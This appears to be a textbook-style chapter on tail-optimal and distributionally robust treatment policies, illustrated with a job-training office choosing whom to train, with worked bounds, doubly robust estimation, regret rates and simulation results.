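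Suppose half the people hold diplomas, and training raises their earnings by $2,000 on average but lowers those of the other half by $1,000 on average. The average effect is a gain of $500, but by the bound, the worst-affected quarter lose at least $1,000 on average. If the office wants no large group to lose, this is enough reason to reject training everyone.

A lower bound requires some limit on how much effects vary among people with the same covariates:

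- If nobody's effect differs from the average for her group by more than $3,000, the worst-affected quarter lose at most $4,000 on average. The worst case is that half of each group are $3,000 above their average and half are $3,000 below it.
- If the standard deviation of effects within each group is at most $3,000, they lose at most about $5,140.

The second limit is easier to justify because it can be calculated from data. The standard deviation of an effect can't exceed the sum of the standard deviations of the two outcomes, both of which can be estimated from an experiment. It equals that sum only if the people who would do best with training are exactly those who would do worst without it. An office that finds this implausible can assume a higher correlation between the outcomes and get a tighter bound, but it has to defend that assumption without evidence.

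For yes-or-no outcomes, such as having a job, the effect on a person can only be $-1$, 0 or 1. *What's the Harm?* links the tail to the fraction of people whom the treatment harms. If that fraction is $\phi$, the tail average of the effects is

$$\max\Big\{-1,\;-\frac{\phi}{\alpha},\;1-\frac{1-\bar\tau}{\alpha}\Big\}.$$

As *What's the Harm?* (2022) explains, the bounds on $\phi$ then become bounds on the tail. Suppose 60% of applicants would have a job without training and 70% with it. Then $\phi$, the share who would have a job without training but not with it, could be anywhere from 0 to 30%. With $\alpha=0.25$, the tail average therefore lies between $-1$, if training leaves everyone in the worst-affected quarter without a job they would otherwise have, and 0, if it harms nobody. Only better covariates could narrow this range.

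### Other ways to limit the change

The density-ratio cap is one of several limits in use, and the table gives the main ones with the lowest mean each allows. As before, $L$ is the density ratio and $Y$ is short for $Y(\pi)$. The notation $(u)_+$ means $\max(u,0)$. In the Wasserstein row, $Z$ is a case (a person's covariates and potential outcomes), $f(Z)$ is her outcome under the policy, and $c(Z,z)$ is the cost of changing her case from $Z$ to $z$. In the last row, $m_g$ is the mean outcome in group $g$.

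| Set | Limit | Lowest mean outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | $L\le 1/\alpha$ | $\max_\eta\{\eta-\tfrac1\alpha\mathbb E[(\eta-Y)_+]\}$ |
| Chi-squared | $\tfrac12\mathbb E[(L-1)^2]\le\rho$ | $\max_\eta\{\eta-\sqrt{1+2\rho}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E[(\eta-Y)_+^2]}\}$ |
| Kullback–Leibler | $\mathbb E[L\log L]\le\delta$ | $\max_{\lambda>0}\{-\lambda\log\mathbb E[e^{-Y/\lambda}]-\lambda\delta\}$ |
| Wasserstein | average cost of changing cases $\le\varepsilon$ | $\max_{\lambda\ge0}\{\mathbb E[\min_z(f(z)+\lambda c(Z,z))]-\lambda\varepsilon\}$ |
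| Known groups | any mixture of the groups | largest $t$ with $t\le m_g$ for every $g$ |

The formulas in the last column are the dual forms. Each one replaces a search over populations with a search over one number.

The chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler sets limit an average of the density ratio's departures from 1, so they allow very large ratios for a few people. Both include two populations from earlier that the density-ratio set excludes. In the first, one person in a million counts five times. The second is the normal distribution shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation, which has a divergence of only about 0.005 by either measure.

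To compare the three sets on equal terms, choose the limits so that each of the other two is just large enough to contain the density-ratio set. If $L\le1/\alpha$ then $\mathbb E[L^2]\le1/\alpha$, which gives $\rho=\tfrac12(1/\alpha-1)$. Likewise $\mathbb E[L\log L]\le\log(1/\alpha)$, which gives $\delta=\log(1/\alpha)$. For the ten applicants under policy A with $\alpha=0.25$, the results are:

| Set | Lowest mean, in thousands | Density ratio of the lowest earner |
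|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 2.40 | 4.0 |
| Chi-squared | 2.03 | 4.7 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 1.72 | 6.0 |

The chi-squared formula looks like the cutoff formula, except that it squares the shortfalls before averaging them. Someone far below the cutoff therefore counts for more than someone just below it. This removes one of the lower-tail average's weaknesses as a welfare criterion, since a transfer from a poor person to a poorer one now raises the score. When $\rho$ is small enough that no one would need a negative weight, the lowest mean is the ordinary mean minus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations. In the diploma example with $\rho=0.1$, that is $8{,}000-0.447\times5{,}874\approx\$5{,}370$.

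Under the Kullback–Leibler limit, the worst population weights each person in proportion to $e^{-Y/\lambda}$, so weights fall smoothly as outcomes improve and never reach zero. Duchi and Namkoong point out that the worst case is infinitely bad unless extremely bad outcomes are rare enough for $\mathbb E[e^{-Y/\lambda}]$ to be finite. The chi-squared set needs only a finite variance, and the density-ratio set needs only a finite mean. The office needn't worry about an infinite worst case because yearly earnings can't fall below zero, but a bank might.

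The *Wasserstein* set lets the adversary change the cases themselves. The distance between two populations is the smallest average change needed to turn one into the other, where the researcher chooses how to measure the size of each change. The set can therefore cover a recession that leaves some applicants with nothing, which no density-ratio cap could. Adjaho and Christensen use sets of this kind to choose policies.

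The dual form comes from a simple inequality. Suppose the adversary turns each case $Z$ into a new case $Z'$ at an average cost of at most $\varepsilon$. For any $\lambda\ge0$,

$$\mathbb E[f(Z')]\ge\mathbb E[f(Z')+\lambda c(Z,Z')]-\lambda\varepsilon\ge\mathbb E\big[\min_z(f(z)+\lambda c(Z,z))\big]-\lambda\varepsilon.$$

Under mild conditions the best $\lambda$ makes this exact. If only earnings can change, and a one-dollar change counts as a distance of one, the lowest mean is the ordinary mean minus $\varepsilon$. This deduction is the same for every policy, so their ranking doesn't change. The set matters more when the adversary can also alter covariates, because a small change can then move an applicant across an eligibility threshold and give her a treatment that is bad for her.

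With *known groups*, the researcher names the groups in advance and allows any mixture of them. The adversary's best choice is to put all the weight on the group with the lowest mean. A group that makes up 1% of the study population can therefore become the entire target population, a density ratio of 100, which the density-ratio set at $\alpha=0.25$ excludes. However, the distribution of outcomes within each group must stay the same. If the office also caps each group's weight at $1/\alpha$ times its original share, the result is the tail of expected outcomes, with group membership as the only covariate. In the diploma example, both versions give $6,000.

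### Divergence sets as mixtures of tail averages

The chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler sets are closely related to the lower-tail average. Duchi and Namkoong use a representation due to Kusuoka, which in terms of outcomes is

$$\min_{Q:\,D(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[Y(\pi)]=\inf_{\mu\in\mathcal M}\int_0^1 W_\alpha(\pi)\,d\mu(\alpha).$$

Here $D$ is the divergence, and $\mathcal M$ is a set of probability distributions over the tail levels, which depends on $D$ and the limit $\rho$. Protecting against such a set of shifts therefore means taking the worst of many mixtures of tail averages.

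Under the chi-squared limit above, the worst mixture for policy A puts 7% of its weight on the tail average at $\alpha=0.1$, 55% on the one at 0.2 and 38% on the one at 0.3. These tail averages are 1, 1.5 and 3, and the mixture gives 2.03, as in the table. For policy B the weights are 18%, 37% and 45%. Gini welfare is also a mixture of tail averages, but its weights are the same for every policy.

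The representation doesn't extend to known groups, because their score depends on who belongs to which group as well as on the distribution of outcomes. Even for the divergence sets, Duchi and Namkoong say it is hard to link a given limit to a particular group size. The office can explain a tail level of 0.25 to the public as the worst-off quarter, but a chi-squared limit of 1.5 has no similarly plain meaning.

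## Learning a tail-optimal policy from data

So far we have assumed that the office knows the distribution of earnings under every policy. In practice it has the records of a few thousand applicants, some of whom trained. It must use these records to estimate how the worst-off would fare under rules that nobody has tried. Fan and colleagues have developed a full method for this, assuming unconfoundedness and overlap.

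### One search for the policy and the cutoff

The function in the cutoff formula now depends on the policy as well as the trial cutoff, so we write it as $V(\pi,\eta)=\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E[\min(Y(\pi)-\eta,0)]$. The office maximizes $V$ jointly over $\pi$ and $\eta$, as Rockafellar and Uryasev did with portfolios.

A person's shortfall is $\min(Y-\eta,0)$, which is −2,000 if she earns $2,000 less than the cutoff. For a fixed cutoff, maximizing $V$ means finding a mean-optimal policy with shortfalls in place of earnings. An office that already has software for mean-optimal policies could run it on the shortfalls at each of, say, 50 cutoffs and keep the policy and cutoff with the highest $V$.

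It still has to estimate the average shortfall under policies it never used. One way is the weighting that Kitagawa and Tetenov use, known as inverse-propensity weighting, which goes wrong if the office misjudges the probabilities. The other way is to model the outcome. The office predicts from the covariates the average shortfall with each treatment,

$$\mu_a(x,\eta)=\mathbb E\big[\min(Y(a)-\eta,0)\mid X=x\big],$$

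and averages the predictions for whatever treatment the policy assigns. This goes wrong if the predictions are poor.

### The doubly robust score

Fan and colleagues combine the two. Each person $i$ gets a score

$$g_i(\pi,\eta)=\eta+\frac1\alpha\Big\{\hat\mu_\pi(X_i,\eta)+\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_i=\pi(X_i)\}}{\hat p_i}\Big[\min(Y_i-\eta,0)-\hat\mu_\pi(X_i,\eta)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_\pi(X_i,\eta)$ is her predicted shortfall under the treatment the policy assigns her, and $\hat p_i$ is the estimated probability that someone like her gets that treatment. The average of the scores estimates $V(\pi,\eta)$.

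The expression in braces is the predicted shortfall plus a correction. The correction uses the difference in square brackets between her actual shortfall and the predicted one. It counts only if she received the treatment the policy assigns, and it then has the usual weight $1/\hat p_i$. The terms $\eta$ and $1/\alpha$ come from the cutoff formula.

Suppose that the office trains two-thirds of applicants by lottery, that $\alpha=0.25$, and that the trial cutoff is $6,000. For a woman with a certain record, the model predicts a shortfall of −2,000 with training and −3,000 without. She trained and earned $5,000, so her actual shortfall was −1,000. Under a policy that trains her, her score is

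$$6{,}000+4\times(-2{,}000+1.5\times1{,}000)=4{,}000.$$

Under a policy that doesn't, the score is $6{,}000+4\times(-3{,}000)=-6{,}000$, because her earnings after training don't show what she would have earned without it. A single score can be negative even though nobody's earnings are, and only the average score is meaningful.

The score is *doubly robust*, which means that the estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. To see why, take people with covariates $x$ whom the policy trains. Let $e$ be their true probability of training and $\hat e$ the estimate, and write $\mu$ and $\hat\mu$ for their true and predicted average shortfalls with training. The braces average $\hat\mu+\frac{e}{\hat e}(\mu-\hat\mu)$, so the error is

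$$\frac{e-\hat e}{\hat e}\,(\mu-\hat\mu).$$

The error is zero if either factor is zero. Suppose the true shortfall is −2,000, the prediction is −2,200, and the true probability is 10% above the estimate. The error is then $20, compared with $200 for weighting alone or modelling alone. The score multiplies this error by $1/\alpha$, which makes it $80 at $\alpha=0.25$.

The product of the two errors has to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. This holds if each error shrinks a little faster than $n^{-1/4}$, which flexible machine-learning methods can often achieve. In a lottery the office knows the probabilities, so the product is zero and the predictions only reduce noise.

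A flexible model fitted to data that include a woman's earnings may reproduce them almost exactly. The correction for her then nearly vanishes, even if the model predicts badly for everyone else. *Cross-fitting* avoids this. The office splits its records at random into several equal parts. For each part, it fits the predictions and the probabilities on all the other parts and uses them to score the people in the part it left out. The office therefore never uses a person's own outcome to predict her shortfall, and everyone still contributes to the final average.

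Learning a tail-optimal policy takes somewhat more work than learning a mean-optimal one, which needs only one prediction model per treatment. Shortfalls change with the cutoff, so the office needs a new model for every cutoff it tries. Fan and colleagues fit these models with random forests, which average many decision trees, and search for the cutoff between the lowest and highest outcomes in the data.

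### The best rule without restrictions

If the office can treat every kind of person differently, the best rule has a simple form. Let $\tau(x,\eta)=\mu_1(x,\eta)-\mu_0(x,\eta)$ be the average effect of training on the shortfall. For a fixed cutoff, it is best to train everyone for whom this is positive. Fan and colleagues prove that, under a mild continuity condition, there is a single number $\eta^*$ for the whole population such that the policy

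$$\pi^*(x)=1\quad\text{if and only if}\quad\tau(x,\eta^*)>0$$

maximizes the tail average.

The mean-optimal rule treats people whose average outcome rises. To compare the two, write $F_a(y\mid x)$ for the share of people with covariates $x$ who would have an outcome of $y$ or less with treatment $a$. Then

$$\tau(x,\eta)=\int_{-\infty}^{\eta}\big[F_0(y\mid x)-F_1(y\mid x)\big]\,dy .$$

The average effect is the same integral with no upper limit. The tail-optimal rule therefore ignores anything training does to earnings above $\eta^*$.

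Suppose everyone with a certain record earns $4,000 without training, and that with training half of them earn nothing and the other half earn $12,000. Training raises their average earnings by $2,000, so the mean-optimal rule assigns them to training. If $\eta^*$ is $6,000, their average shortfall below it is $2,000 without training and $3,000 with it, so the tail-optimal rule leaves them out. If $\eta^*$ is $10,000, the average shortfalls are $6,000 and $5,000, so the tail-optimal rule assigns them to training, as it does whenever $\eta^*$ is above $8,000.

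So the office might train these people in a prosperous town but not in a poor one, even though the course would have the same effect on them in both. Mo and colleagues pointed out that the unrestricted mean-optimal rule stays best when the mix of people changes. The tail-optimal rule may not, because a new mix can move $\eta^*$.

### How fast regret shrinks

If the estimate of $V$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth for every policy and cutoff at once, the learned policy's regret is at most $2\varepsilon$. The best policy's true tail average is at most $\varepsilon$ above its estimate, which is no higher than the estimate for the learned policy and cutoff. That second estimate is at most $\varepsilon$ above the true $V$ for the learned policy and cutoff, which is no higher than the learned policy's true tail average because a wrong cutoff can only understate it.

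How large $\varepsilon$ is depends on how many different policies the office compares. The usual measure is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of people for whom the class contains a rule for every possible pattern of treat and don't treat. For straight-line rules on two covariates, it is 3. For decision trees it roughly doubles with each extra level. Fan and colleagues prove that, in large samples,

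$$\mathbb E[\text{regret}]\;\le\;\frac{C}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\Pi)}{n}},$$

where $C$ depends on the spread of outcomes and on overlap. This is the rate that Athey and Wager obtained for the mean, except that the constant grows as $\alpha$ falls.

The bound shows how regret scales but is far too loose to predict its size. One part of the constant is $30/\alpha$ times the typical size of a score. With $\alpha=0.25$, 9,223 people (the size of the National Job Training Partnership Act Study) and a linear rule on two covariates, that part alone adds more than twice the typical score to the bound.

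Fan and colleagues explain the factor $1/\alpha$ partly by noting that only a fraction $\alpha$ of the sample informs the estimate. A short calculation makes this precise. Suppose the office knows the right cutoff and sees $n$ people's outcomes under one policy. Let $d$ and $s$ be the average and the standard deviation of the shortfalls within the worst-off group. Everyone else has a shortfall of zero, and the standard error of the estimated tail average works out as

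$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2+(1-\alpha)\,d^2}{\alpha n}}.$$

The *effective sample size* is therefore $\alpha n$. At $\alpha=0.25$, an office with 10,000 records can estimate the tail average about as well as it could estimate a mean from 2,500 records. By this calculation, the error grows only as $1/\sqrt\alpha$, more slowly than the bound. The bound grows faster because it also covers cutoffs that are far too high, where almost everyone has a shortfall and nothing offsets the factor $1/\alpha$. The bound is probably pessimistic for small $\alpha$.

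Mandal gives bounds for three uncertainty sets, all of which include a term for the product of the prediction and probability errors. The remaining terms are a bias term and a sampling term, which both shrink as $1/\sqrt n$ up to logarithmic factors. The last column uses the matched limits from the previous section.

| Set | Bias term | Sampling term | Both at $\alpha=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | $4/\sqrt\alpha$ | $10/\alpha$ | 8 and 40 |
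| Chi-squared, limit $\rho$ | $8\sqrt{1+2\rho}$ | $10\sqrt{3+2\rho}$ | 16 and 24.5 |
| Kullback–Leibler, limit $\delta$ | $4\delta$ | $10\,e^{\delta}$ | 5.5 and 40 |

The units are $M/(\kappa\sqrt n)$, where $M$ is the range of outcomes and $\kappa$ is the overlap constant. The sampling terms also carry a factor that grows with the number of policy parameters. The chi-squared set is larger than the density-ratio set, but its sampling term is smaller because it scales as $1/\sqrt\alpha$ rather than $1/\alpha$. These are upper bounds, so chi-squared policies may not have lower regret.

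These numbers are also for a different problem from the one Fan and colleagues solve. Mandal takes the tail over kinds of people, using the advantage of a rule over its opposite, as Mo and colleagues do. He also assumes that a policy changes smoothly with its parameters. That suits rules that give a probability of treatment, but not a yes-or-no threshold, where a tiny change in a parameter can switch someone from no training to training.

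### Faster rates and why the tail resists them

Regret can shrink faster when the treatments are about equally good for only a few people, because mistakes are then rarer. Kitagawa and Tetenov showed this for mean welfare. Suppose the share of people whose average effect is smaller than $t$ in absolute value shrinks at least as fast as $t^m$ as $t$ falls to zero. Then regret shrinks as $n^{-(1+m)/(2+m)}$, which is $n^{-2/3}$ for $m=1$ and approaches $1/n$ for large $m$.

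Mandal extends this to robust policies. The estimated worst case has a bias of order $1/\sqrt n$, which outweighs any faster improvement. He removes this bias by estimating the dual parameters, the counterparts of the cutoff, on a separate part of the data. This gives the faster rate for Kullback–Leibler sets, and for chi-squared sets if the limit is small enough.

The argument requires the dual function to curve downwards around its peak, so that the data determine the parameters precisely. It may not do so for the density-ratio set, because the curvature of $V$ is $-f(\eta)/\alpha$, where $f(\eta)$ is the density of outcomes at $\eta$. If hardly anyone has an outcome near the cutoff, the peak is flat, as in the ten-person example at $\alpha=0.5$. Mandal leaves open whether a fast rate is possible for this set.

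Fan and colleagues prove a faster rate for the tail average of outcomes, but they assume the curvature. They assume that there is one best pair of policy and cutoff, and that $V$ falls by at least a fixed multiple of $\text{distance}^{\,r}$ away from that pair. Regret is then of order $(\mathrm{VC}(\Pi)/n)^{r/(2r-1)}$, or $n^{-2/3}$ for $r=2$. The proof also assumes that the propensity scores and average shortfalls are known exactly. The two results are compatible because the faster rate relies on curvature that could not be derived for the other result.

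### A simulation with synthetic applicants

To test the method in samples of realistic size, Fan and colleagues created a synthetic population for which they knew the right answer. They trained a Wasserstein generative adversarial network on the records of the job-training study. In such a model, one neural network produces artificial records and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They used it to generate a million synthetic applicants, each with earnings both with and without training. The best linear rule they found on education and past earnings had a lower-tail average of $1,119 at $\alpha=0.25$. They then drew 1,000 samples at each of several sizes and applied the method to every sample.

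| Sample size | Average overestimate | Standard deviation | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $192 | $216 | 93.1% |
| 5,000 | $82 | $137 | 93.7% |
| 10,000 | $44 | $95 | 94.9% |

The method overstates the best attainable tail average by 17% with 2,000 people and by 4% with 10,000. At $\alpha=0.8$ the overestimates are about the same in dollars, from $211 down to $53, but they are 2% or less of the true value of $9,475.

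Fan and colleagues report the bias without explaining it. Maximizing over noisy estimates pushes the result up on average, and here the office maximizes twice. Suppose two policies both have a true tail average of $1,000, and the office estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $200. The higher of the two estimates is about $1,113 on average, because the office tends to pick a policy it has overestimated.

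The choice of cutoff adds to this, even when there is only one policy. The expected maximum of $V$ in a sample is at least as high as the maximum of its expected value. Policy A's tail average at $\alpha=0.5$ is 5.2. In a random sample of two people from its distribution, the worst-off half is simply the lower earner, who averages 6.64. With four people, the lower two average 6.0. Small samples tend to miss the very poorest. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that this bias always goes in the same direction and is at most of order $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ times the range of outcomes, which is again the effective sample size. (They work with losses, so in their terms a small sample understates the worst case.)

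In the simulation, the bias fell faster than that. With five times as many people, it fell by a factor of 4.4, while the standard deviation fell by a factor of 2.3.

An office that needs a cautious estimate can reverse the bias by splitting its data. It chooses the policy and the cutoff on one half, then averages the scores for that pair over the other half. Luck in the first half can't inflate this average, and a wrong cutoff can only understate the tail average, so the estimate is biased downward. The drawback is that each step uses fewer people.

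### Confidence intervals

The intervals in the table are the usual estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which the office calculates from the spread of the scores. Fan and colleagues prove that these intervals are valid in large samples if outcomes are bounded and there is a single best pair of policy and cutoff. The intervals are for the tail average of the best policy in the class, and the learned policy's tail average may be lower.

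The coverage is better than the bias would suggest. With 2,000 people, the bias is 0.89 standard deviations. If the estimates were normally distributed and the intervals matched their spread, only about 86% of the intervals would contain the truth, so the intervals were probably wider than that spread. This is plausible because the highest of several noisy estimates varies less than any one of them. In the example with two policies, the higher estimate has a standard deviation of $165, compared with $200 for each estimate alone.

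If several policies tie for best, the estimate behaves like the maximum of several normal variables, and the textbook interval has no coverage guarantee. Fan and colleagues use a bootstrap here. They perturb everyone's score at random, scale the perturbation down, find the new maximum, and measure how much it moved. Repeating this many times shows how much the maximum would vary from sample to sample. The bootstrap interval is wider than the textbook one. On the real job-training data at $\alpha=0.25$, the bootstrap interval ran from $146 to $915, and the textbook interval from $439 to $622.

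The bootstrap requires a complete new search for each resample, so the simulation tested only the textbook intervals. It also treated the propensity score as known. It reported how well the method estimates the best tail average, but not the regret of the policies the method chose. The simulation is therefore good evidence about the estimate but much weaker evidence about the policy.

### Finding the maximum

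For a given policy, $V$ is concave in the cutoff and easy to maximize. Maximizing over policies is harder. As the office moves a linear threshold, the estimate stays constant until the line crosses someone, and then it jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't show how to improve the policy. There may also be many local maxima.

Fan and colleagues use *simulated annealing*. The algorithm repeatedly changes the rule and the cutoff at random. It keeps every improvement and sometimes keeps a change for the worse, so that it can escape from a local peak. As the search goes on, the algorithm "cools", which means that it accepts worse changes less often. It is certain to find the best rule only if it cools infinitely slowly, and Fan and colleagues recommend plotting the progress of the search to check that it has settled. The regret bound still holds if the search misses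 the maximum by an amount that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, but no plot can prove that a search has come so close. The benchmark of $1,119 also comes from annealing, so if a better rule exists, the true overestimates are smaller than the table shows.

Qi and colleagues assume a randomized experiment with known probabilities. They replace the jumps with a smoother function that they can write as one convex function minus another. At each step, a *difference-of-convex* algorithm replaces one of the two with a straight-line approximation at the current rule, solves the resulting convex problem, and starts again from the solution. Each step is easy, and none makes the rule worse by the smoothed criterion. In general, such algorithms are guaranteed only to reach a point where they can make no further progress, which may not be the best one. The best rule for the smoothed problem may also differ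 from the best rule for the original.

Very large problems require *mini-batches*, small random samples that the algorithm processes one at a time. For the tail criterion, it adjusts the model to do better on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of each batch. Because small samples tend to miss the worst cases, they tend to underestimate the tail loss slightly. Levy and colleagues show that large enough batches make this bias harmless. Their methods examine about $1/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ cases to get within $\epsilon$ of the best value, however large the data set, and no method can do much better in the worst case. In their experiments with image classifiers, the bias was negligible even with batches of ten, and the methods needed 9 to 36 times less computation than using all the data at each step. Their theory assumes a convex loss, so it applies to training a classifier or a prediction model but not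 to searching over treatment thresholds.

### Estimating whole distributions first

An office can also estimate each patient's whole distribution of outcomes first and choose the criterion for scoring treatments afterwards, as Fang and colleagues do. They prove that regret is at most twice the largest error in the estimated scores. The office can switch from the mean to a quantile or a tail average without refitting.

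In simulations with 1,000 patients and ten covariates, they compared this approach, using random forests, with the direct method of Qi and colleagues at $\alpha=0.25$. When the effect of treatment was linear in the covariates, both methods chose the wrong treatment for about 8% of patients. When it was nonlinear, the random forests chose wrongly for 12% and the direct method for 24%. In both settings, treatment shifted each patient's outcome distribution without changing its shape, so the same rule was best for both the mean and the tail average. The simulations therefore don't test whether either method can find a tail-optimal rule that differs from the mean-optimal one.

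Another test used data on 1,046 participants in a trial of HIV drugs, where the outcome was the change in the number of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. Over 200 random splits of the data, the worst-off quarter of the test patients lost an average of 105.4 cells under the forest rule for the tail average and 108.0 under the direct method. The averages varied by about 20 from split to split, so this difference is small by comparison. A forest rule for cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people weigh gains and losses, did slightly better, at 104.6. This can happen because the forest rule for the tail average maximizes the within-group tail, while the test measured the pooled one.

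Computing time is a reason to prefer the forests if the office wants several rules. Fitting and testing three rules took about 4 seconds with the forests and 194 seconds with the direct method. However, most of the 194 seconds went on tuning, and the forests were fitted without tuning. Once tuned, the direct method took under 2 seconds.

The office could use the same estimated distributions for the pooled tail. It would calculate $\tau(x,\eta)$ from them at one cutoff for all patients, instead of a separate cutoff for each kind of patient, and then search for the best cutoff. Without the doubly robust score, though, it would have no way to correct errors in the estimated distributions.

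### When the data hardly cover some treatments

These methods compare every policy in the class, and the regret bounds assume that the data cover each of them. Suppose caseworkers trained only one in a hundred applicants over 55. Evaluating a policy that trains them all means counting each trained applicant over 55 a hundred times, so the estimate depends on a handful of people. If those few happened to do well, the search may well choose this policy.

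The pessimistic approach scores each policy by the bottom of its confidence interval. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) does this for a large family of criteria that includes the tail average. The method estimates the distribution of outcomes under each policy and calculates a bound, $R(\pi)$, on the error in the estimated share of people below any given outcome. If outcomes have a range of $D$, the estimated tail average can then be wrong by at most $R(\pi)\,D/\alpha$. The office subtracts this amount from each policy's estimate and chooses the policy with the highest result.

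If all the bounds hold, the learned policy's true tail average is at least its penalized score. That score is at least the best policy's penalized score, which is at most two penalties below the best policy's true tail average. Regret is therefore at most $2R(\pi^*)\,D/\alpha$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy, so the data only have to cover the best policy well. Wan and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in terms of sample size and overlap.

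If a policy assigns some people a treatment that nobody like them received in the data, the plain weighted version of the method treats their outcome as the lowest possible. Earlier pessimistic methods for the mean gave such a policy a score of minus infinity, even if this applied to only a few people.

The guarantee requires very large penalties. Consider a study of 9,223 people, two-thirds of whom got training by lottery, and straight-line rules on two covariates, with $\alpha=0.25$ and 95% confidence. The main formula of Wan and colleagues gives an $R$ of about 0.63 for training everyone and 0.90 for training no one. After multiplying by $D/\alpha$, the penalties differ by more than the whole range of outcomes. The office would therefore prefer training everyone to training no one whatever the data showed, because more people in the study got training. A sharper version of the bound cuts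 the difference to a little over a third of the range, which is still much larger than any realistic effect of a training course. To get useful answers from a study of this size, the office would have to shrink the penalty, and then the proof would no longer apply. The method also requires the office to know the true propensity scores, which it does after a lottery but not when it relies on caseworkers' records.

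## Choosing the tail level

The office must choose a tail level before it can use any of these methods. This level sets the smallest group protected, the largest density ratio allowed and the effective sample size, so protecting smaller groups also means planning for more extreme populations and accepting noisier estimates.

### What a smaller α costs

The table shows how much precision is lost at each level in a study of 9,223 people, the size of the job-training experiment. The last two columns assume normally distributed outcomes under a single policy. The tail average then lies $\varphi(z_\alpha)/\alpha$ standard deviations below the mean, where $z_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the standard normal distribution and $\varphi$ is its density. The last column gives the standard error of the tail average divided by the standard error of the mean.

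| $\alpha$ | Largest density ratio | Effective sample size | Tail average, in standard deviations below the mean | Standard error relative to the mean's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4,612 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2,306 | 1.27 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 922 | 1.76 | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 461 | 2.06 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 92 | 2.67 | 4.6 |

Halving $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the guarantee by 0.80 standard deviations, the next halving by 0.47 and the third by 0.38. Because the early halvings lower it most, an office that has already accepted $\alpha=0.25$ gives up relatively little by going lower. But the standard error grows fastest at the smallest levels.

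Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) show in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* that if the office raises the cap on the density ratio by a small fraction $\varepsilon$, the tail average falls by about $\varepsilon$ times the distance between the cutoff and the tail average. For the ten applicants under policy A at $\alpha=0.25$, the cutoff is 6 and the tail average is 2.4. Raising the cap by 10%, from 4 to 4.4, lowers the tail average by $0.1\times3.6=0.36$, to 2.04.

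Earnings are much more skewed than a normal distribution, so the tail average drops more as $\alpha$ first falls below 1. In the job-training experiment, the linear rule that Fan and colleagues learned for $\alpha=0.8$ gives average earnings of \$16,404 over 30 months, but its tail average at $\alpha=0.8$ is only \$9,662. The tail average excludes the best-paid fifth, who earn about \$43,000 each. Guarding against populations in which anyone's weight can be up to 1.25 times as large therefore lowers the average the office can promise by 41%.

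### Six rules from one experiment

Fan and colleagues learned a separate rule for each of six tail levels and scored every rule at every level. Each rule determines who is offered training, which people may decline. The table shows estimated earnings in dollars, with standard errors in brackets. The last two rows show the policies of offering training to everyone and to no one.

| Policy | Poorest quarter | Poorest half | Everyone |
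|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule for $\alpha=0.25$ | 531 (47) | 3,331 (148) | 15,773 (266) |
| Best rule for $\alpha=0.3$ | 525 (48) | 3,485 (141) | 16,093 (261) |
| Best rule for $\alpha=0.4$ | 501 (43) | 3,522 (131) | 16,232 (230) |
| Best rule for $\alpha=0.5$ | 495 (46) | 3,525 (128) | 16,266 (231) |
| Best rule for $\alpha=0.8$ | 467 (41) | 3,493 (132) | 16,404 (231) |
| Mean-optimal rule | 453 (41) | 3,460 (124) | 16,673 (227) |
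| Train everyone | 451 (40) | 3,419 (120) | 16,520 (218) |
| Train no one | 377 (40) | 2,981 (120) | 15,241 (218) |

The rule for the poorest quarter offers training to 35% of applicants. Compared with training everyone, it raises the average for the poorest quarter by \$80 but lowers the average for the poorest half by \$88 and the overall average by \$747. So an office choosing it to help "the poor" would want to be sure it meant the poorest quarter and not the poorest half.

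The last step down in $\alpha$, from 0.3 to 0.25, is a bad trade here. It gives each person in the poorest quarter \$6 more but lowers the overall average by \$320. Moving from the mean-optimal rule to the rule for 0.3 gives them \$72 more and lowers the average by \$580.

All these differences are uncertain. The standard error of the \$78 gap for the poorest quarter would be about \$62 if the two estimates behind it were independent. They aren't, because they come from the same people, and Fan and colleagues leave a proper test of whether one policy beats another to future work. The \$531 estimate is also the highest the search could find, and such a search overstated the best tail average by \$44 in the simulation with 10,000 synthetic applicants. A bias of that size would account for more than half of the \$78, though the comparison is rough because the synthetic population was better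 off at the bottom than the real one.

The bootstrap interval at $\alpha=0.25$ runs from \$146 to \$915, a width of 145% of the estimate. The width falls to 33% of the estimate at $\alpha=0.5$ and 15% at $\alpha=0.8$. Fan and colleagues used only 100 bootstrap draws, so the ends of the intervals are noisy. The low end at $\alpha=0.25$ is implausible in any case, because a linear rule can train everyone, so the best linear rule can't do worse than that policy, and the textbook interval for training everyone starts at \$373. The high end is harder to dismiss, and it leaves open the possibility of a rule much better than any the search found.

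The data also don't determine which rule to use. At $\alpha=0.3$, the best linear rule trains 51% of applicants. When Fan and colleagues added the square and cube of years of education to the score, the best rule trained 33%. Both rules have an estimated tail average of \$918, but overall average earnings are \$16,093 under the linear rule and \$15,810 under the other. An office that looked only at the tail average would have no reason to prefer the linear rule, even though average earnings are \$283 higher under it.

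The two readings of the criterion also call for different levels. Caring about the poorest quarter is reasonable. As protection against a change of population, though, $\alpha=0.25$ means planning for a place where the average applicant earns \$531 in two and a half years, or less than \$18 a month. A government seems unlikely to roll out a training programme there. If the office fears only a mild shift, in which some people's weight in the population rises to at most 1.25 times its current value, the mean-optimal rule guarantees \$9,609, only \$53 less than the most that any rule can guarantee.

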